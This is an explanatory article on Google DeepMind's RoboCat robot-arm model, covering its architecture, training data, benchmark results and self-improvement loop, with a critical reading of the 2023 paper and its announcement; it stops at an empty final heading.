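# RoboCat: Google DeepMind's self-improving robot agent of 2023

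## What is RoboCat, and how does it work?

RoboCat is a neural network that controls robot arms. Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced it on 20 June 2023. A single RoboCat model can operate arms from different manufacturers. An operator gives it an image of a finished task, such as an apple lying in a bowl, and the model moves the arm to bring about a similar result. It learns new tabletop tasks from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Copies of the model also recorded practice data for training the next version, which is why the title of the main technical account, *RoboCat* (2023), by Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, includes the word "self-improving". Bousmalis and colleagues called the system a "foundation agent" in June and changed this to "generalist agent" in the revised version that *Transactions on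 Machine Learning Research* published in December.

RoboCat grew out of a shortage of robot data. Language models train on text that people have already written, and the biggest now use tens of trillions of tokens (the fragments they divide text into), as Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot*. No such archive exists for robot movements, so someone has to record them, often on a physical machine in real time with a person at the controls. Much research therefore dealt with one robot task at a time, and Google DeepMind's announcement, *RoboCat* (2023), cited the time needed to collect real-world data as one reason for slow progress towards general-purpose robots. In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), industry insiders said good robot data was still hard to obtain, although the Chinese supply was growing fast.

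RoboCat's designers hoped that one model, trained on their existing recordings of many robot arms doing many tasks, could learn a new task from only a few demonstrations.

### Gato, the model before RoboCat

DeepMind had already tried pooling data on a much wider scale. In May 2022 it announced Gato, a model that Scott Reed and colleagues described in the paper *A Generalist Agent*. Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, and it predicts the next token in a sequence. Its designers converted text, images, video game button presses and robot joint readings into tokens, so the same network could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks.

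On real hardware, Gato only stacked blocks, with one type of arm. With shapes that were absent from its training data, it succeeded in about 50% of attempts, the same as a model built only for stacking. To teach Gato to stack blue on green instead of red on blue, the researchers recorded 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. They then fine-tuned Gato, training the finished model a little further on this small set. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 60% of attempts at the new stack, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

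Earlier training clearly helped, but it was hard to tell which part of it made the difference. In another of the team's tests, pretraining a smaller Gato only on text and images did not help it swing up a pole in simulation, and made it worse at a simulated assembly task. The roboticist Eric Jang, then at the robotics company 1X, guessed in *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023) that such doubts led the team to study transfer between robots in a more controlled way.

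RoboCat keeps Gato's transformer and its method of turning actions and joint readings into tokens. It trains only on robot data, without the games, captions and conversation used to train Gato. It also has a different image encoder, receives its task as a goal image, and learns to predict future camera images as well as actions.

### From camera image to arm movement

At every time step, RoboCat receives two camera images of the workspace, the goal image, and a set of readings from the arm. For a real Panda arm handling fruit, the readings are 19 numbers that cover the seven joint angles, the position of the gripper, the pose the arm's controller is aiming for, how far the gripper is open, and whether it is holding something. Gato's method rescales each number to between −1 and 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, and uses the number's bin as its token.

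RoboCat converts images into tokens with a separate encoder, known as a VQ-GAN. The encoder reduces a picture of 128 by 128 pixels to an 8-by-8 grid of vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook, producing 64 tokens. The team trained the encoder beforehand, together with a decoder that rebuilt the picture from its tokens, then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder. Freezing it saved a good deal of computation, because every training image needed converting only once. The encoder's training images included scenes from simulated control tasks and ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, so RoboCat as a whole drew on some material from outside robotics.

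The transformer outputs action tokens one at a time, each depending on those already chosen. The number of tokens depends on the arm. A real Sawyer arm needs five: three for the direction and speed of the hand, one for rotation about the vertical axis and one for the gripper. A Panda needs seven because its hand can also tilt. The KUKA arm in the experiments had a three-fingered hand and needed fourteen, six for the arm and eight for the fingers. A conventional controller translates these commands into joint movements, then the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats. Jang considered generating a variable number of tokens the right way to scale to hundreds of robot types, because designers don't need to build a separate output module for each one.

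Each Panda and KUKA arm had two wrist cameras, but RoboCat did not use them, which may have limited its performance. When the team trained small single-task models to fit gears onto pegs, adding the wrist cameras raised their success rate from 13% to 36%.

The full model has 24 layers and 1.18 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its context, the input it can use at once, is 1,024 tokens. Images take up so many tokens that only roughly three time steps fit. The real arms ran at 10 or 20 steps a second, so RoboCat's memory covers about a third of a second at most. The goal image remains available only because the input repeats it at every step.

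### What the model learns to predict

Training uses recorded episodes, each of them one attempt at a task from start to finish. Bousmalis and colleagues adjust the model's parameters, θ, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$
J(\theta) = \underset{\text{episodes}}{\text{average}}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log p_\theta(a_{t,i}\mid h) + \sum_{t,j}\log p_\theta(I_{t+k,j}\mid h)\Big]
$$

Here a stands for the tokens of an action and I for those of a camera image. The index t counts the time steps of an episode, while i and j give a token's place within its action or image. The letter h stands for the arm readings, camera images and goal image that the model has received so far and uses to predict a token. The value of k is 5.

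The sum on the left rewards the model for giving high probability to the action that the person or program in the recording took. This is behaviour cloning, in which the model imitates recorded actions and does no trial and error of its own. The sum on the right rewards it for predicting the tokens of the camera image five steps later. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so predicting the next one would teach the model little. The image predictions serve as an additional training objective. RoboCat does not plan with them, and only the action tokens move the arm.

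### Goal images

Bousmalis and colleagues define a task by its valid starting states and the end states that count as success. For "insert the apple into the bowl", any arrangement with the apple outside the bowl is a valid start, and any arrangement with the apple inside is a valid end. A goal image shows one valid end state, but RoboCat does not have to reproduce it exactly. If the bowl is on the left in the image but in the middle of the actual workspace, putting the apple in it still counts as success. The definition excludes tasks whose success cannot be judged from the final state alone, such as shaking a bottle and putting it back where it was.

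Each training episode also needs a goal image, and the episode's own last frame can serve as one. Researchers call this a hindsight goal. For example, if the arm tries to put an apple in a bowl but drops it beside the bowl, the episode still shows how to get an apple to that spot, so it can be used for training with its last frame as the goal. Hindsight goals require no human labelling, and they let the team use failed attempts, including those of RoboCat's own copies.

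A hindsight goal, however, matches its episode in every detail, including the bowl's position. For successful episodes, the team could instead use the last frame of a different success at the same task. An episode that ends with the apple in a bowl on the left might be given an image of the apple in a bowl on the right as its goal. Both endings show what matters for the task, an apple in a bowl. This method requires knowing which episodes succeeded, which for many real-world tasks was determined by a classifier trained on human labels.

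For RoboCat-lim, a model of the same size trained on fewer tasks for comparison, the team sampled successful and failed episodes equally often and gave half of the successful ones a goal taken from another episode. For the gear tasks, the final model used only successful episodes and gave them triple weight, a precaution that Bousmalis and colleagues say may have been unnecessary. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations worked best when failed episodes were left out.

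The operator still has to give RoboCat a picture of the finished task. In the experiments, the team always had these pictures because they had already recorded people doing each task. The model doesn't accept written instructions, and Bousmalis and colleagues list language among future additions.

### Testing the design

To compare the new encoder, the VQ-GAN, with Gato's, the team trained RoboCat-lim once with each on the same data. Gato's encoder divides an image into patches and learns to represent them as the rest of the network trains. It did better on most kinds of training task, but the VQ-GAN generally did better on tasks the team had held back from training. These included an unfamiliar colour order, a set of shapes new to that arm, and towers and pyramids for an arm that had only ever stacked two blocks. Slightly worse performance on familiar tasks was a reasonable trade because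 the aim was a model that adapts to new ones.

To test finer design choices, the team used far smaller models, with 62 million parameters, which stacked blocks with a simulated Panda arm. One series of tests left all red-on-green stacks out of training and varied how many steps ahead (k) the model had to predict. Raising k from 0, where the model predicts only the next token of the current image, to 5 increased success on those stacks by about 50% in relative terms. Predicting more than five steps ahead lowered success again.

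Training the model to predict future pixels instead of future tokens made little difference on the training tasks, but success on new tasks fell to zero. The arm appeared to ignore the goal image and carry out some other task. A larger codebook also did no harm on the training tasks, but it steadily reduced success on new ones. The VQ-GAN's advantage depended on both the image prediction and the ImageNet photographs in its training data.

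Jang thought these results had the same cause, which was that a model that keeps only what its training tasks require loses details that a later task needs, whereas predicting whole future images forces it to retain them. That explanation fits the results, although none of the tests isolates it. The 50% figure is also weaker evidence than it appears. The small models trained on hindsight goals alone, and each trial began from the exact starting position of the recording that supplied the goal, which made the job much easier than RoboCat's usual one. The team also didn't repeat its training runs to see how much results vary by chance, because it considered that too expensive. The VQ-GAN's advantage on new tasks is better supported, since it appeared in both the small models and the full-size one.

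### Robots, tasks and data

The team used 36 real robots: 17 Sawyer arms, 15 Panda arms and 4 KUKA arms. Each stood in a standard cage in front of a basket with a 25 cm square base and cameras at its front corners. The cage and 116 printed shapes in red, green and blue came from an earlier project on stacking, *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee and colleagues, 2021). Lee and colleagues varied the shapes so that just picking one up and setting it on another would often fail. Many slide off unless the robot turns them first.

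RoboCat's designers also added gears that fit onto pegs with 1 mm to spare, model fruit and vegetables, a bowl, and a wooden shape-sorting toy for toddlers. The base holding the pegs was fixed in simulation but could slide in the real basket, which made inserting a gear considerably harder.

Each of RoboCat's 253 tasks is a "task variation", which combines an embodiment (a particular robot body, with its own arm, gripper, sensors and possible commands) with a skill, a set of objects and an arrangement, such as which colour goes on top. Lifting an apple and lifting a banana with the same arm therefore count as two tasks. The tasks were less varied than the total suggests, since 162 of the 240 training variations consist of stacking one object on another. The remaining 13 variations were used only for fine-tuning.

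| Embodiment | Numbers per action | Task variations | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Sawyer | 7 | 33: stacking | 1.20 million |
| Simulated Panda | 7 | 83: stacking, towers, pyramids, lifting and inserting gears | 2.59 million |
| Real Sawyer | 5 | 99: stacking, a tower, an inverted pyramid, lifting vegetables | 137,000 |
| Real Panda | 7 | 25: lifting fruit; lifting, inserting and removing gears | 122,000 |
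| Real Panda, fine-tuning only | 7 | 12: fruit into and out of a bowl, wooden shapes into and out of a board | none |
| Real KUKA, fine-tuning only | 14 | 1: lifting a large gear | none |

Other AI agents, trained in simulation, produced about 3.1 million of RoboCat's 4.06 million training episodes. The team trained a separate agent for each simulated building task using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. These agents had access to the exact position of every object, which a real robot with cameras lacks, and the team removed this information from the recordings before training RoboCat on them. Similar agents, transferred from simulation to real Sawyer arms, supplied recordings of real stacking.

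People provided the demonstrations for most of the other real tasks and for the simulated gear tasks. More than 100 operators in four countries spent over 4,000 hours steering arms through a web page with a 3D mouse. Some sat next to the robot, and others worked remotely from camera images, with less success. People tend to pause between stages of a task, whereas the trained agents move smoothly and efficiently. The operators also spent some episodes just moving objects around so that the next attempt would start from a new arrangement, and the team found that this made the resulting models more robust.

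The remaining training data came from RoboCat itself. The team ran fine-tuned copies of earlier versions on the real arms and recorded their attempts at eleven of the training tasks. Even with these attempts, only about 260,000 episodes, or 6% of the total, came from real arms. The simulated scenes did not look realistic and matched the real arms only roughly. After a million training steps, the team halved the weight of all simulated data to concentrate the rest of the training on real robots.

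## How well did RoboCat perform?

Bousmalis and colleagues usually measured success over 100 episodes per task, each with a different goal image and a new random arrangement of the objects. On real robots, people counted the successes by eye, because the automatic success detectors were right only about 90% of the time. An older scoring program for stacking also missed clear successes when the arm finished at the wrong height.

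Small differences in score between RoboCat and other models mean little. Over 100 episodes, a model with a true success rate of 50% can easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Training adds more variation, but the team trained each model only once to limit costs. *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, the earlier stacking project, averaged the results of two training runs for its camera-based models trained on real data.

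### Tasks from training

The team trained a single model, the generalist, on all 240 training variations and tested it on 141 of them, 25 of which used real robots. The human success rates below come from the operators who steered the real arms.

| Task | RoboCat | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Sawyer: stacking | 82% | – |
| Simulated Panda: stacking | 80% | – |
| Simulated Panda: pyramids | 65% | – |
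| Simulated Panda: towers | 60% | – |
| Simulated Panda: lifting gears | 88% | – |
| Simulated Panda: inserting gears | 75% | – |
| Real Panda: lifting gears | 94% | 94% |
| Real Panda: inserting gears | 77% | 77% |
| Real Panda: removing gears | 97% | 84% |
| Real Panda: lifting fruit | 54% | 95% |
| Real Sawyer: stacking red on blue | 80% | 74% (all stacking) |
| Real Sawyer: stacking blue on green | 45% | 74% (all stacking) |
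| Real Sawyer: lifting vegetables | 54% | 63% |
| Real Sawyer: tower | 23% | 50% |
| Real Sawyer: inverted pyramid | 17% | 52.6% |

The figures for simulated gears are slightly doubtful. Bousmalis and colleagues also list results for each gear size, which average 80% for lifting and 71% for insertion.

In simulated stacking and pyramid building, RoboCat came within about 10 points of the agents that had produced its training recordings, even though they had exact object positions and it did not. It fell further behind on tower building. In real red-on-blue stacking, where the agents that produced the recordings also worked from images, RoboCat outperformed them.

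RoboCat handled real gears about as well as people did, but it often failed to pick up a piece of fruit, which people found easy. This may be partly because it had more human data for the gears. Each real gear task had between 6,400 and 8,800 successful demonstrations, while each of the fruit, vegetable and building tasks used for self-improvement had only about 400 to 3,200. For the self-improvement tasks, the team also added many episodes recorded by copies of RoboCat, but most of these were failures.

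In *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*, Eric Jang pointed to the operators' low success rates. He thought making the arms easier to steer, so that a tower demonstration took 30 seconds instead of 60, would help more than almost any new algorithm. Better demonstrations might well have helped, but the team had already excluded failed human attempts at these tasks from the training data, and RoboCat still built towers less than half as often as the operators did.

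### New tasks

The team next fine-tuned a separate copy of the generalist on each of 13 new tasks, using 500 or 1,000 successful demonstrations. It tested each copy over 25 episodes every 5,000 training steps, then tested the best version of each over 100 episodes.

| New task | After 500 demonstrations | After 1,000 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit into a bowl | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| Fruit out of a bowl | 64% | 72% | 89% |
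| Wooden shapes into a board | 6% | 13% | 84% |
| Wooden shapes out of a board | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Lifting a large gear with the KUKA hand | 56% | 86% | 88% |

The KUKA result is the most impressive. RoboCat had trained only on two-fingered grippers, yet after 1,000 demonstrations it controlled the three-fingered hand almost as well as the operators did. To do so, it had to output twice as many numbers per action as it ever had before.

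RoboCat did badly at inserting the wooden shapes. It had to find the right hole and turn the piece to fit, while the board could slide around. Google DeepMind's announcement nevertheless listed "solving a shape-matching puzzle" among the tasks RoboCat could adapt to, which describes removing the pieces much better than inserting them. In the June version of the paper, Bousmalis and colleagues reported a 99% success rate for removing the shapes after 1,000 demonstrations, but in the December version they reported 82%.

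More demonstrations usually helped, although the results for single objects fluctuated. For example, the success rate for putting a strawberry in the bowl fell from 92% after 500 demonstrations to 84% after 1,000, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

### What RoboCat-lim could adapt to

The team used RoboCat-lim, the comparison model trained on fewer tasks, to study which kinds of change the model could handle. RoboCat-lim had trained only on building tasks, nearly all simulated. Its only real-robot training was red-on-blue stacking with a Sawyer, using four of the benchmark's five sets of shapes. The team tested it on 23 tasks held back from training.

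Without fine-tuning, RoboCat-lim could stack the fifth set of shapes with a simulated Sawyer after training on them with a simulated Panda. It could also stack blue on green with the simulated Panda, but not with the simulated Sawyer. This is probably because the Panda's training included towers and pyramids, some with a blue block on a green one, while the simulated Sawyer's included only pairs stacked in other colour orders.

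On the KUKA, RoboCat-lim scored zero before fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because both the arm readings and the commands were new to it. Bousmalis and colleagues give its success rate after fine-tuning as 69% in one passage and "nearly 80%" in another.

RoboCat-lim also scored zero at stacking blue on green with a real Sawyer, but 100 human demonstrations brought it to 82%, and 500 brought it to 88%. The same numbers of recordings from a trained agent worked less well, bringing it to 63% and 84%. RoboCat-lim had learned entirely from agents' recordings, so it evidently didn't need new data in the same style. The 88% scored by a copy devoted to this one task is nearly double the final generalist's 45%.

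The full RoboCat did better than RoboCat-lim on the tasks both had trained on, and it also learned the fruit-and-bowl tasks better. Bousmalis and colleagues attribute this to its broader training. That is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways. RoboCat-lim's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, peaked at one-twentieth of RoboCat's, and its image encoder had trained on a narrower set of pictures.

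### Gato and the stacking specialists

The team compared RoboCat with earlier models on a standard stacking benchmark, using the same Sawyer robots. The task was to put a red object on a blue one, using five sets of shapes that all the models had seen in training. RoboCat's average success rate was 80%, compared with 78% for Gato and 79% for BC-IMP, a group of stacking-only models from *Beyond Pick-and-Place*. The team recounted the older models' successes by eye to judge all three by the same standard.

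RoboCat and Gato tied on average, but they had different strengths. RoboCat succeeded 87% of the time on the first set of shapes, compared with 58% for Gato, while on the fifth set Gato reached 96% and RoboCat 68%. *A Generalist Agent* reports that Gato's result came from an earlier version of its architecture. RoboCat's wider range of robot skills neither hurt nor clearly improved its overall performance on this benchmark.

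RoboCat-lim succeeded at blue-on-green stacking 88% of the time, compared with 60% for Gato, and both models used the same 500 human demonstrations. Bousmalis and colleagues mention two differences in a footnote. Gato's fine-tuning included extra simulated episodes of the task, which helped it, but Gato had never trained on this set of shapes, while RoboCat-lim had already stacked them red on blue. The 28-point gap is too large to be explained by chance over 100 episodes, but some of it probably comes from RoboCat-lim's familiarity with the objects.

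### Pretrained vision models

Another way to build a robot controller is to start from a network that already recognises images well. The team tested 59 such networks with different architectures, training pictures and training methods. They added a small network to each that combined the image features with the arm readings and chose an action, then trained each combination by behaviour cloning, one task at a time. Letting the vision network change during this training worked much better than freezing it.

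The best two, NFNet-f6 and Swin-L, had both learned from images paired with text. They were competitive with RoboCat at simulated stacking but worse at towers and pyramids. On real robots they fell far behind, both on RoboCat's training tasks and on the new tasks with fruit and the KUKA hand. With 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, they did worse than RoboCat with 500.

The main reason seems to be how much data each model could use. A vision model had seen plenty of pictures but no robot actions, so it had to learn control from the recordings of one task. RoboCat could draw on what it had learned from other tasks and other arms. The simulated results show how much the vision models depended on plentiful data. For stacking blue on green with a Panda, they performed as follows:

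| Training episodes for the task | NFNet-f6 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 87% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% |
| 500 | 36% | 6% |

RoboCat's size also affected its performance. Both vision models are much smaller, with 438 million parameters for NFNet-f6 and 197 million for Swin-L. A RoboCat with 364 million parameters still matched them at simulated pyramids but did worse at towers. The comparison isn't equal, because the smaller RoboCat had to learn every task at once, but it shows that shared training alone was not enough.

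Jang concluded that data from real robots would remain valuable, but he was surprised that the team had not also trained a network from random starting values on the same 1,000 demonstrations. Without that test, it is hard to say how much the vision models' earlier training on pictures helped, or how well a network could do with 1,000 demonstrations alone. The closest substitute is a network that Gato's developers trained from scratch, which almost never stacked blue on green. That result makes it unlikely that demonstrations alone explain RoboCat-lim's 88%, though it covers only one task and a different network.

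### The fixed-board test

The team used the gear tasks to look for transfer from simulation to real robots, because only the simulated training episodes had a fixed board under the pegs. They tested a RoboCat with 364 million parameters with the real board in three set-ups.

| Real board | Gear insertion |
|---|---|
| Free to move | 38% |
| Fixed, facing the same way as in simulation | 64% |
| Fixed, facing the opposite way | 40% |

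Fixing the real board in place improved performance when the board matched the simulated one, but barely helped when it was reversed. The board was kept from sliding in both cases, so the difference suggests that the model was using something it had learned in simulation.

The real data alone could also explain the result, since the human operators might have recorded most of their demonstrations with the board near that position. To check, the team trained separate models on only the real recordings of each insertion task. These models succeeded 13% of the time with a moving board and 8% with a fixed one, so they showed no sign of such a bias. This is weak evidence, however, because a bias would be hard to detect at such low success rates.

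The full RoboCat inserted gears in 87% of attempts with the fixed board and 77% with the moving one. The gap was wider for a smaller model trained on fewer tasks, and Bousmalis and colleagues took the difference as a further sign that skills transfer between tasks. But the full model cut failures by a factor of about 2.7 in both set-ups, which would by itself narrow the gap. The models also differed in both size and number of training tasks, so the comparison can't separate those two effects.

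Jang found the transfer explanation reasonable but wanted the reverse experiment. The team could let the board slide in simulation, train on that, and check whether insertion with a sliding real board rose to 64% or more. This would directly test whether the simulated practice was responsible.

### Would the results hold in another laboratory?

Jang doubted that they would. He suspected that even changing the size of the basket would change the numbers, and thought that different tasks and robots almost certainly would. He saw this as a problem for all robotics research, including his own, because each experiment depends on hundreds of small choices that researchers may not notice. He argued that bolting down the board probably mattered more than any of the design choices the team had compared. His concern is understandable given the 26-point difference in the fixed-board test.

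The standard cages also made RoboCat's test conditions very uniform. The team varied the arms and objects far more than the surroundings, so the success rates give little idea of how well RoboCat would work at a cluttered kitchen counter. In the December version of their paper, Bousmalis and colleagues added that all the robots worked in a controlled laboratory with similar-looking backgrounds. They hoped later systems would handle different basket textures and more varied places.

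## What did "self-improving" mean in practice?

RoboCat was self-improving in the sense that copies of it recorded training data for the next version. A copy practised a new task on real robots, and the team then trained a new model on those recordings and all the earlier data.

### The loop, step by step

First, people demonstrated a task that the current generalist had not trained on, such as lifting a potato with a Sawyer arm. The team then fine-tuned a copy of the generalist on 500 or 1,000 successful demonstrations, making up to 50,000 small adjustments to its parameters. The resulting specialist could lift potatoes but might lose some of its skill at older tasks.

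The specialist then practised on real arms, with images from the human demonstrations as its goals. It made an average of 10,000 attempts per task, according to Google DeepMind's announcement. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it did not improve, and the attempts became useful only when the team trained another model on them.

Before that, the team gave every recorded episode a goal image, as it did for the rest of the training data. Bousmalis and colleagues then combine the new episodes with the old ones. In simplified notation, the next training set is

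$$
N = D \cup \bigcup_{y} (H_y \cup S_y)
$$

The next generalist's training set combines the existing data with human demonstrations of each new task and the episodes generated by that task's specialist. The next generalist therefore trains on old and new tasks together.

The team then trained a new image encoder and a new generalist. In principle, the encoder also learns from the enlarged pool, but for the final RoboCat the team trained it without the human recordings of fruit and vegetable lifting, using other pictures of such objects instead. The team reused the specialists' recordings but not their parameters.

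### Success detectors and policy pools

The team needed an automatic way to tell which of the thousands of practice attempts had worked. For most real-world tasks, it trained a success detector, a small image classifier that uses images from three cameras around the basket to predict whether the task is done at each time step. People labeled the training data by watching recordings of demonstrations and robot attempts and marking when the task went from unsolved to solved or back. Software copied each label forward to the next mark, so an episode of 1,200 time steps usually needed fewer than five marks, and often just one.

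About one in ten of the detectors' judgements is wrong. These mistakes matter most when the team takes an episode's goal image from the end of a different successful episode. If a detector wrongly passes an attempt that left the potato in the basket, the team may pair that attempt with an image of a lifted potato, and the model then learns movements that do not lead to the goal.

For example, suppose a specialist succeeds in 33 of 100 attempts, and the detector misclassifies about 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It would accept about 30 real successes and 7 failures as successes, so nearly one in five of the accepted attempts would be false. Hindsight goals avoid this problem because an episode always reaches its own last frame.

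The objects also had to be in a suitable position for the next attempt. A robot cannot insert a gear that is already on its peg, and programming an arm to undo a task can be almost as hard as the task itself. The team therefore grouped tasks that reset the table for one another, and called each group a policy pool. Removing a gear, for example, prepares the table for inserting it, and vice versa. One pool had nine tasks, because the robot could lift, insert or remove each of the three gears. Before each episode, the success detectors determined which tasks were possible, and the software picked one at random. The robots needed no separate resets, and the changing order left the objects in more varied positions than a fixed routine would have.

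The eleven tasks that the specialists practised for the final RoboCat needed simpler methods. Eight involved lifting, and the robot could attempt these in any order because a dropped carrot lands back in the basket. The other three involved building, and a hand-written program from the earlier stacking project found the coloured blocks and moved them to new places. The gear pool helped with testing, but all of RoboCat's real gear training data came from human operators.

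People remained involved at every stage. They chose and demonstrated the tasks, labelled recordings for the success detectors, and decided how much weight to give each kind of data. They also started and stopped the data collection and set up the training of the next model. The loop automated the practice attempts and most of the work of sorting them. If every attempt ran to its time limit, the robots practised for about 1,260 hours in total, and an operator would otherwise have had to steer them throughout.

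### How much data the specialists recorded

Bousmalis and colleagues list the human and self-generated episodes for each of the eleven tasks but give no totals. Their figures add up to 112,295 self-generated episodes, of which 37,467 (33%) were successful, and 31,819 episodes recorded by people, of which 21,759 were successful.

By the same arithmetic, specialists recorded about 43% of the real-robot training episodes but just under 3% of all training episodes, because there was much more simulated data.

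These percentages are a poor guide to how much the data influenced the model. By default, the team sampled every task equally often, however many episodes it had, and drew equally from its successful and failed episodes. The 15,155 episodes of building an inverted pyramid therefore counted for about as much as a simulated stacking task with more than twice as many. Each successful pyramid episode also came up four or five times as often as each failed one. For the final model, the team gave more weight to the gear tasks and, late in training, less to simulation.

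It is also unclear whether the team used failed human demonstrations. Bousmalis and colleagues write that they left them out for the eleven tasks and used only successful gear episodes, but their episode counts include the failures in both cases. Excluding all failed demonstrations would raise the specialists' share of the real-robot episodes from 43% to 46%.

The final generalist had much more human help than the specialists. The team needed 500 or 1,000 successful human demonstrations to fine-tune a specialist, but people supplied about 2,000 per task on average, and the extra ones also went into the generalist's training data. For some tasks, people remained the main source of successful examples. Specialists lifted the strawberry in 195 of 2,366 attempts, for example, while people supplied 2,052 successful demonstrations.

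### Did the practice help?

The best evidence comes from a small controlled experiment. The team trained two models with 364 million parameters each, less than a third of the full RoboCat's size. Both trained on RoboCat-lim's building tasks and on 500 human demonstrations for each of four new tasks: lifting an apple, lifting a banana, lifting a peach, and stacking a blue block on a green one. One also trained on the specialists' attempts at the new tasks.

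The model with the self-generated data did better on all four. Bousmalis and colleagues call the procedure "significantly better" than adding the demonstrations directly to the generalist's training data, but don't state the size of the gains in their text.

The two models differed only in the self-generated data, so this is good evidence that the practice helped, probably by adding variety. Five hundred demonstrations cover a limited range of object positions, and equal sampling repeats them very often. The specialists made between 8,000 and 14,200 attempts at each of these four tasks, and every attempt shows some way of moving the objects.

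The comparison may not be entirely fair. The team fine-tuned its specialists on either 500 or 1,000 demonstrations, so some of the practice data may reflect more human teaching than the other model received. The experiment also does not show whether practice was a better use of robot time than recording more demonstrations. Testing this would have required a third model, trained on extra human data.

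For a broader comparison, the table below shows the specialists' success rates, calculated from their recorded episodes, beside those of the full-size RoboCat, the generalist that trained on their data.

| Task | Successful human demonstrations | Specialists' attempts | Specialists' success rate | New generalist's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a carrot | 2,819 | 9,633 | 33% | 50% |
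| Lifting a cucumber | 3,162 | 9,728 | 42% | 50% |
| Lifting a pepper | 1,938 | 9,339 | 24% | 49% |
| Lifting a potato | 2,553 | 9,870 | 28% | 67% |
| Lifting an apple | 1,956 | 14,175 | 57% | 40% |
| Lifting a banana | 2,320 | 10,908 | 42% | 59% |
| Lifting a peach | 2,200 | 13,534 | 18% | 57% |
| Lifting a strawberry | 2,052 | 2,366 | 8% | 60% |
| Stacking blue on green | 424 | 8,012 | 52% | 45% |
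| Building a tower | 926 | 12,494 | 38% | 23% |
| Building an inverted pyramid | 1,409 | 12,236 | 9% | 17% |

The generalist's result for the strawberry appears under "lemon" in the list of individual task results. The label is almost certainly wrong, because the specialists never practised lifting a lemon and Bousmalis and colleagues discuss the strawberry result elsewhere.

The generalist did better than the specialists on eight of the eleven tasks, averaging 47% to their 32%. It did worse at stacking blue on green, building the tower and lifting the apple. The difference in stacking is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two are probably real. Bousmalis and colleagues fairly conclude that the generalist usually performed about as well as the specialists or better.

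It is much harder to say why the generalist succeeded more often than the specialists. It had extra human demonstrations and trained on many other tasks, either of which could have helped even without the practice data. The specialists' rates may also be too low, because the team collected episodes whenever it had a new version of RoboCat, and the averages may include attempts by weak early specialists. People counted the generalist's successes by eye, whereas software probably judged most of the practice attempts.

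These differences could matter a lot. In blue-on-green stacking, the specialists that collected the data scored 52%, while a fine-tuned copy of RoboCat-lim reached 88%.

### The rise from 36% to 74%

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, after 500 demonstrations per task, the initial RoboCat succeeded 36% of the time on tasks it had not seen before, while the final version succeeded 74% of the time on the same tasks. The company described this as a "virtuous cycle", in which learning more tasks makes RoboCat better at learning others.

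The 74% appears to cover only the tasks with fruit and a bowl, which are six of the 13 new tasks. After 500 demonstrations, the final RoboCat averaged 84% at putting fruit into the bowl and 64% at taking it out, for a mean of 74%. The mean across all 13 tasks is 56%, mainly because RoboCat almost always failed to fit the wooden shapes into their board. The fruit-and-bowl tasks were a reasonable choice, since Bousmalis and colleagues also used them to compare RoboCat with RoboCat-lim, but a reader of the announcement would not know that the figure left out the other seven tasks.

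The initial model was apparently RoboCat-lim or something very close to it. If so, it had never trained on a real Panda, the arm used in all six fruit-and-bowl tasks. The final RoboCat's training data included about 122,000 episodes from real Pandas. People recorded roughly two-thirds of these, including every gear episode, and the rest came from specialists practising fruit lifting. The final model had therefore already trained on lifting peaches and strawberries with the same arm before the team fine-tuned it to move them into and out of a bowl. The two models also had different learning rates and image encoders.

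The rise is too large to be due to chance, and the practice data may well have contributed to it. But human operators supplied most of the new Panda data, so the self-generated episodes cannot account for all of it. In its announcement, Google DeepMind attributed the improvement to RoboCat's "growing breadth of experience", which fits the evidence better than practice alone.

The team could have measured the effect of practice by training a second full-size model on the same human and simulated data, without the self-generated episodes, and then fine-tuning both models on the bowl tasks. The small controlled experiment did something similar, but it tested the models on the tasks the specialists had practised, so it didn't test whether practising one task makes the next one easier to learn, as the idea of a virtuous cycle requires.

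### One round of improvement

The reported results cover only one full step of the self-improvement loop, from models equivalent to RoboCat-lim to the final RoboCat, although several older models helped to collect practice data. In the June version of the paper, the caption to the diagram of the loop described RoboCat as able to improve itself iteratively, without giving a number. In the December version, Bousmalis and colleagues added a sentence to the caption saying that the experiments demonstrate "one successful iteration of this process".

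A second round might have brought further gains, since better specialists would succeed more often and record more useful data. The gains might also have been small, particularly on tasks such as the inverted pyramid, where most attempts fail. Errors could also build up if each new model learned from the detectors' mistakes and its predecessor's clumsy movements. A single iteration is not enough to tell which effect would dominate.

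### The safety statement

In a statement on possible risks, included in both versions of the paper, Bousmalis and colleagues warn that people may trust a robot too much if it seems human, and that skills transferred from one arm to another could cause unwanted movements. Their robots used a controller that yields to contact forces and has built-in safety mechanisms. The team limits RoboCat to research use. They also describe human labelling of successes as a starting point for making robots follow human preferences, and suggest adapting the methods developers use to align language models.

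The RoboCat paper describes the self-improvement loop as partly implementing reinforcement learning. A model acts, a classifier trained on human judgements labels the outcomes, and the next model trains on the results. The loop therefore raises some of the same safety concerns as reinforcement learning, and the paper cites earlier work on whether reinforcement learning agents would tend to seek power.

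The RoboCat paper stresses that the agent's self-improvement is "not autonomous". This is more cautious than Google DeepMind's announcement, which described RoboCat's ability to "independently learn skills and rapidly self-improve". People start and stop the data collection, and the robots run frozen versions of the model. The next version learns afterwards from a fixed set of recordings, so the model doesn't learn while a robot is acting.

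## How was RoboCat received, and what followed?

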